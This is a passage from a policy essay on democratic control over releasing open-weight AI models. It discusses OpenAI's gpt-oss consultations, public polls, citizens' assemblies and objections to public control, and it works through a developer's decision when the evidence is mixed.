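Developers seldom have to explain why they did not consult the public, so we can partly only guess at their reasons. One possible reason is lack of time. This is a fair objection to holding an assembly on every release, but a weak one in OpenAI's case, because Altman posted his poll 168 days before the launch, and OpenAI's 2023 exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project had collected the views of 1,000 Americans in two weeks. A developer with less time could ask the public about a standing rule for releases instead of about each release.

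Developers have a better case for using secrecy to limit what they tell people than to avoid consulting them. Rivals could learn from a description of an unreleased model, and attackers could learn from the details of a dangerous test. OpenAI dealt with this by giving its three reviewers unpublished material and everyone else a summary. People need only a rough idea of what a model can do to answer a question about releasing it, and Altman had already given X users that much.

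Competition is the most serious reason for not consulting the public. If the public had told OpenAI to keep gpt-oss closed, people could still have downloaded Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI would have lost users to its Chinese rivals, and the public would have been hardly any safer. This argument holds for a model that adds little to what is already available, but it is much weaker for one that goes far beyond existing open models, because its developer would be creating new danger. A government could also consult the public on a rule for all the companies in its country, so that no single company loses by asking, though the rule would not bind companies abroad.

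Developers can reasonably say that few ordinary people have the expertise to judge whether ProtocolQA is a good test, and a poll on it would be worthless. But after experts estimated that gpt-oss posed a small added risk, somebody still had to decide whether to accept it. OpenAI has also consulted non-experts, since it let anyone with an X account vote on which model to build.

The table sets out the record. An entry of "not established" means that the question is open, not that the developer asked nobody.

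| Developer | Who was asked | Question put | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Anyone who saw Altman's poll on X | Which of two kinds of model to open | The smaller model fits the leading option, but may have been planned anyway |
| OpenAI, spring 2025 | Developers, through a form and events; three early partners | What they wanted from an open model and how they would use it | One developer's idea gained support inside the company |
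| OpenAI, before August 2025 | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang | Whether the method for estimating misuse was sound | OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, 2026 | No consultation found | None found | None found |
| Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Amazon, makers of Apertus | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Participants in ten funded projects | What rules AI systems should follow | No known effect on release |
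| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | What principles a chatbot should follow | An experimental model trained on their principles |

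## How much weight public views should carry in a release decision

The public has a good claim to decide how much risk from open-weight models is acceptable, but a much weaker claim to vote on each model. The polling evidence so far, which comes mostly from one American poll in 2023, is enough to put open release on a government's agenda but not to justify a rule, let alone settle a particular release.

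### Access to models and control over them

People who call open weights "democratic" usually mean that more people can use the models and build on them. *Democratising AI*, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, separates four things that "democratising AI" can mean:

- **Use:** more people can use AI.
- **Development:** more people can help to build and adapt it.
- **Profits:** more people share in the money it makes.
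- **Governance:** more people influence the decisions about it.

Publishing weights serves the first two aims directly, and it may spread profits if small firms earn money from an open model. It does nothing to share governance. Moonshot alone decided to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which gave access to anyone with enough hardware.

The open letter that Microsoft published in August 2026 blurs this distinction by promising Americans "greater control" through open models. A hospital that runs its own copy controls that copy, but not what strangers do with theirs or whether the developer publishes the next model. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that people wrongly conflate democratisation with open source, and defines participation as having an "informed, meaningful, and powerful say over technology".

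Wide access and public control can conflict. Suppose a country held a binding vote on publishing the most capable models and rejected it two to one, the same margin as in AIPI's 2023 poll. A developer that published anyway would widen access but override the public's decision. Seger and colleagues think governance should take precedence here, since it is how a society weighs access against its other aims. This doesn't imply that the public should vote against release, and if it voted in favour, publishing would serve both access and control.

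### Why the public might be owed a say

The argument for public control rests on three premises: people exposed to a serious risk are owed a say in it, nobody can undo publication, and a few firms now decide for everyone.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) make the first premise more exact in *Democratic AI is Possible*. They think the case for deciding something democratically is stronger when the decision affects third parties, those people can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the process. Open release of a very capable model seems to meet all three conditions. For example, a fraudster using AI can steal the savings of someone who has never used it. But the premise covers only some releases, because a small model that adds nothing to what criminals already have doesn't meet the third condition.

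Exposure to risk justifies public control over the release standard, but it doesn't follow that people should vote on each model. For new drugs, elected legislators write the law and an agency applies it to each product. The United States largely lacks public control over the standard for open weights, because the guidelines of August 2026 exempt American open models from even voluntary testing. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI technologists for setting risk tolerances themselves, without democratic deliberation. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss fits that criticism, because the company itself judged the small added biological risk acceptable.

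People who would benefit from a release are also affected by the decision. If potential victims of fraud deserve a say, so do patients whose hospital could have used the model.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that the consent of the governed includes the power to revoke it later. The second premise, that publication can't be undone, means people can't revoke their consent to open weights, so their only effective chance to refuse is before publication.

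Withholding a model's weights causes losses that cannot be undone, even if the developer releases them next year, because patients and researchers who could have used the model this year will have gone without it. The irreversibility of a release is also a weaker reason to withhold weights when similar ones are already in circulation. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns that small risks can compound, so the public should consider the whole series of releases rather than just the latest one.

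The third premise is true of each model, but less true of what people can download overall. If one firm holds back, another may publish something similar a few months later. According to an analysis in Just Security, Chinese firms have kept releasing more capable open models despite American export restrictions, and the spread of these models is far harder to contain than that of physical goods.

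Elected governments have also had the chance to restrict open weights and mostly declined. This gives releases at most a weak form of democratic authorisation, since few voters knew that anyone was making the choice. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, which discusses the written principles Anthropic uses to train its chatbot, Abiri (2026) argues that a company can be thoughtful and open about its decisions and still lack democratic authority to make them. The argument also applies to a developer that explains its release decision well, as Moonshot did.

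Supporters of open release can argue from this same premise. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that holding open models back would leave users and businesses reliant on a handful of firms. If the public objects that too few companies have power over AI, forbidding release would give those companies more of it. A public that restricts open weights because of this concern would also need to regulate hosted models.

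### Objections to public control

Most people don't know what weights are, and many of their answers to pollsters don't reflect opinions they actually hold. Their knowledge of AI in general is also patchy. The Future of Life Institute found that just under half of Americans could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, which matters for judging misuse. Ovadya and colleagues reply that non-experts shouldn't make technical decisions, any more than they should diagnose patients, but that many decisions about AI depend on values. They add that citizens' assemblies have handled problems of similar complexity after hearing from experts. Their argument applies to people who have had days to learn, but not to poll respondents who first heard of weights in the question.

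A majority might also give too little weight to research or to the freedom to publish. Few people study or adapt open models, so a ban would take away nothing that most voters would notice. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against a view of democracy in which the majority discovers the right values and pushes minorities to go along. Public control of release could take that form if people banned open models out of a general dislike of AI.

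Democracies already guard against this danger through courts and constitutions, which limit what a majority may forbid. American judges might well treat some weights as protected speech. A government can also be required to show that a restriction prevents a specific harm, and to preserve some access for researchers. These protections limit the public's power without handing the decision to the company. Ovadya and colleagues point out, in reply to libertarian critics, that freedom to publish does not normally include freedom to endanger others.

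The objection that people in other countries would have no vote is harder to answer. But today a company in San Francisco or Beijing decides for everyone, so a decision by a national public would at least include some of the people affected. Foreign developers may still publish their own models, whatever that public decides. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. How much that should worry a voter depends on how close foreign developers are to publishing an equivalent model, since a national restriction achieves little if they are a few weeks away and a lot if they are two years away.

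In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes broader participation altogether. Two of the five objections are that it duplicates existing institutions and that it uses so many resources that it leads to injustices of its own. Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. This is persuasive for single releases, since an assembly on each model would be very expensive and would mostly attract people with time to spare. But participation duplicates existing institutions only if they are doing the job, and no American agency decides how much risk from open weights is acceptable. An assembly could help write a standard for Himmelreich's more democratic agencies to apply.

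### The case that open weights serve democracy

Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, argues for open weights in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, late 2026). Gladstein describes a dissident planning a protest overnight with AI. If she uses a hosted model, her questions go to a company, where a government can demand them or a spy can steal them, whereas a model on her own laptop sends nothing. Hosted models also generally require a card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people, while anyone can download an open model. The ACLU, a US civil-liberties group, also argues that open models are good for freedom.

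If people need private tools to organise against a government, then access to open models is part of what makes democracy possible, much like a free press, and a majority shouldn't be able to abolish it. Public control in one country can also damage democracy in another. An American assembly could vote to withhold a model the dissident relies on, and she would have no say in the decision.

Her case supports access to good open models, though not necessarily to every model. Her own government can download the same weights and has far more hardware to run them on. The largest open models won't fit on her laptop, and Gladstein concedes that the models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need, so she would gain most from mid-sized models. She might lose little under a rule that restricted only the few most dangerous models, but she could lose a great deal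 if the threshold were low. An assembly on open weights should hear from someone in her position before it chooses a threshold.

### Whether people want a say, and whom they trust

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, and not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development. The pollster surveyed 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. But AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about.

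The two findings are easy to reconcile. Respondents lose nothing by agreeing that the public should decide, and if the question named billionaires as the alternative, few would have sided with the billionaires. Those who agreed may also want different things, some a referendum and others only an act of Congress. Fathom found similarly modest enthusiasm in its 2026 survey, in which 43 percent called community input in AI decisions "very important", one of the lowest figures on its list.

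The poll's sponsor, Who Decides, had an interest in the result. It has raised $10 million and wants to unite groups working on AI around a shared agenda (Gioino, 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*). That is a reason to find the exact wording before quoting the poll, as with AIPI's.

People are less sure whom they would trust with powerful AI. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. They first asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent answered 6 or higher and 48 percent gave the maximum.

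They then asked whom people would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". The most popular single answer was "none of the above". Of those who made a substantive choice, more than half apparently picked one of the two partnerships.

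Sargent and colleagues read "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of those respondents may have firmly believed that nobody on the list could be trusted. Each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring raised their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23 percent, with other factors held constant. This gives some support to deciding on open weights internationally, even though 72 percent of the same respondents also rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher.

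The survey doesn't show whether people would trust the public itself, because the public wasn't on the list. It also doesn't measure views on open release. Sargent and colleagues describe a world without oversight as one in which anyone with the weights and the hardware, even a hobbyist, could run the most powerful systems. That is close to what open release means, but respondents saw only the words "no oversight necessary".

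A 2025 Fox News poll offered different options and got different results. Asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent of voters chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. No institution came close to majority trust in either survey. A body that decided on open weights would have to earn trust after it was set up, for instance by publishing its reasons.

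### What each kind of evidence can justify

Public views can affect whether decision-makers take up the subject at all, what standing rule they adopt, and what they do with a particular model.

| Evidence | Setting an agenda | Choosing a standing rule | Settling one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | Yes | As a check on whether people can live with the rule | No |
| Assembly's recommendation | Yes | Yes, if the assembly considered the alternatives and somebody accountable adopts it | Only by applying conditions the assembly set in advance |
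| Open comments | Yes, by raising problems that officials had missed | For finding flaws and better wording | For facts about the model |
| Election result | Yes, if candidates campaigned on it | Yes, by giving the winners authority to legislate | No |

Polls are useful for showing that officials have ignored something many people worry about. They can't settle which rule to adopt, because respondents react to one sentence and never have to deal with exceptions or drawbacks. A single public comment can change a decision if it contains a decisive fact, whether it comes from a large company or a student. The number of comments should carry no weight, and Seger and colleagues consider input from self-selected participants a weak basis for legitimacy.

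An election gives legislators real authority over open weights, even if no voter was thinking about the subject, but it doesn't reveal what voters think of it. Bores co-wrote New York's law on the safety of advanced AI, ran for Congress in 2026 on that record and lost the Democratic primary, after outside groups on both sides had spent more than $40 million. Voters were choosing between candidates, so his loss doesn't show that the district opposes AI regulation. Even a large majority in the polls doesn't guarantee a law. Gioino compares AI with gun control, where close to 90 percent of Americans support background checks but Congress still rarely acts.

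An assembly's recommendation has the best claim to shape a standing rule, and a developer or government can decide beforehand how far to be bound by it. Ovadya and colleagues describe a scale of such commitments. At the lowest level, the company decides alone. At the next, it receives recommendations and interprets them as it likes. At the third, which they say could apply to the release of a new model, the assembly produces a complete decision that the company must carry out unless it uses a veto procedure it fixed in advance. Above that, the decision is binding, though possibly for a limited time such as two years. At the two highest levels, certain events automatically trigger a binding process, and at the very top the public also controls when and how such processes happen.

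For open weights, it seems sensible to start by letting the developer veto the assembly's answer, provided it publishes its reasons. The developer could then stop a release if testers find a new danger, but would find it awkward to overrule the assembly merely because the answer is bad for business.

### A developer with mixed evidence

Suppose a developer has a new model that passes nine of ten safety tests. In a national poll, 46 percent oppose publishing the weights, 23 percent support it and 31 percent are unsure. A citizens' assembly of 60 people has voted 38 to 22 for releasing models of this kind after a six-month delay. What should the developer do?

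The developer should start with the failed test, since nine passes can't make up for one serious failure. If the model failed because it sometimes answers harmful requests, that matters little for an open release, because anyone could retrain a model that had passed to answer them too. But if testers retrained the model as an attacker would, and it then gave substantial help with hacking power stations, the developer should withhold the weights until it has fixed the problem, regardless of the poll and the assembly's vote. The assembly voted for a delay, presumably assuming that the model would be safe enough by the end of it.

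Now suppose the failure is borderline. Neither the poll nor the assembly supports publishing today, and they may also agree about the delay. The poll let people choose only support or opposition. If all the supporters would accept a delayed release, half the population would accept it as long as slightly more than a third of everyone else (27 of the remaining 77 points) did too. So the developer should offer a hosted model for now and use the six months for further testing. *Beyond the Binary* recommends roughly the same approach, with openness depending on safety that the developer can demonstrate.

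Whether six months is worth it depends on a comparison. Let *b* be the benefit people lose because they have only the hosted model during the delay, *h* the harm from a serious danger that testers haven't found yet, and *p* the chance that the delay lets them find and prevent it. Waiting is better if

*p* × *h* > *b*

If *p* is 2 percent, the harm must be more than 50 times the lost benefit to justify the delay. Experts are best placed to estimate *p*. Weighing the harm against the loss to hospitals, researchers and dissidents is largely a question of values, so the assembly's view should count there. The developer should ask whether the members saw a comparison like this one. If they picked six months because it sounded reasonable, their vote is stronger support for some delay than for six months in particular.

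During the delay, the developer could pay an independent pollster to ask a new sample about publishing after six months. A random half would first read a briefing approved by both sides. If most people could accept publication then and the retest went well, the developer should publish. If even the briefed half remained two to one against, the disagreement would be real. Because the developer would have a strong commercial reason to favor one answer, it should then take the result back to the assembly, or ask the legislature for a rule, before doing anything irreversible.

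If a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the third month of the delay, most of the harm the delay was meant to prevent could happen anyway, and the case for waiting would be much weaker. The assembly should say in advance whether such a release ends the delay. Otherwise the developer would again be deciding alone, when it is under the most pressure to publish.

### Consultation held for show

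A company that has already decided to release a model's weights can use public consultation to make the decision look shared. The simplest way to check is to ask the company, before any responses come in, what result would lead it to withhold the weights. If no result would, the public has no say in the release, though it may still influence smaller matters such as the licence.

Ovadya and colleagues suggest also asking whether the company has committed publicly or only privately to act on the result, and whether its normal planning leaves room for the result, with staff responsible for carrying it out. They also ask whether the company could bind itself legally if it wanted to. For open weights, one can also ask when the company promised the weights to customers. If the consultation begins after that date, the company would have to break a commercial promise to change anything.

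Who set the question matters as well. A company that asks which of two models to open, as OpenAI did in a poll on X, leaves out people who want neither. Some companies publish how many people took part in a consultation and how satisfied they were, but not their answers.

A consultation that changes nothing may still be honest, because the public may agree with what the company had planned. A sincere consultation can also leave all the power with the company. Anthropic later used one clause from its Collective Constitutional AI project to train a deployed model, but Ovadya and colleagues still place the project only one step above the company deciding alone. They say it could have gone a step higher if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, edit, and accept or reject what people proposed. A developer consulting on open weights could easily do this by publishing a page beforehand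 that states which results would stop the release, which would delay it, and who inside the company may overrule those results.
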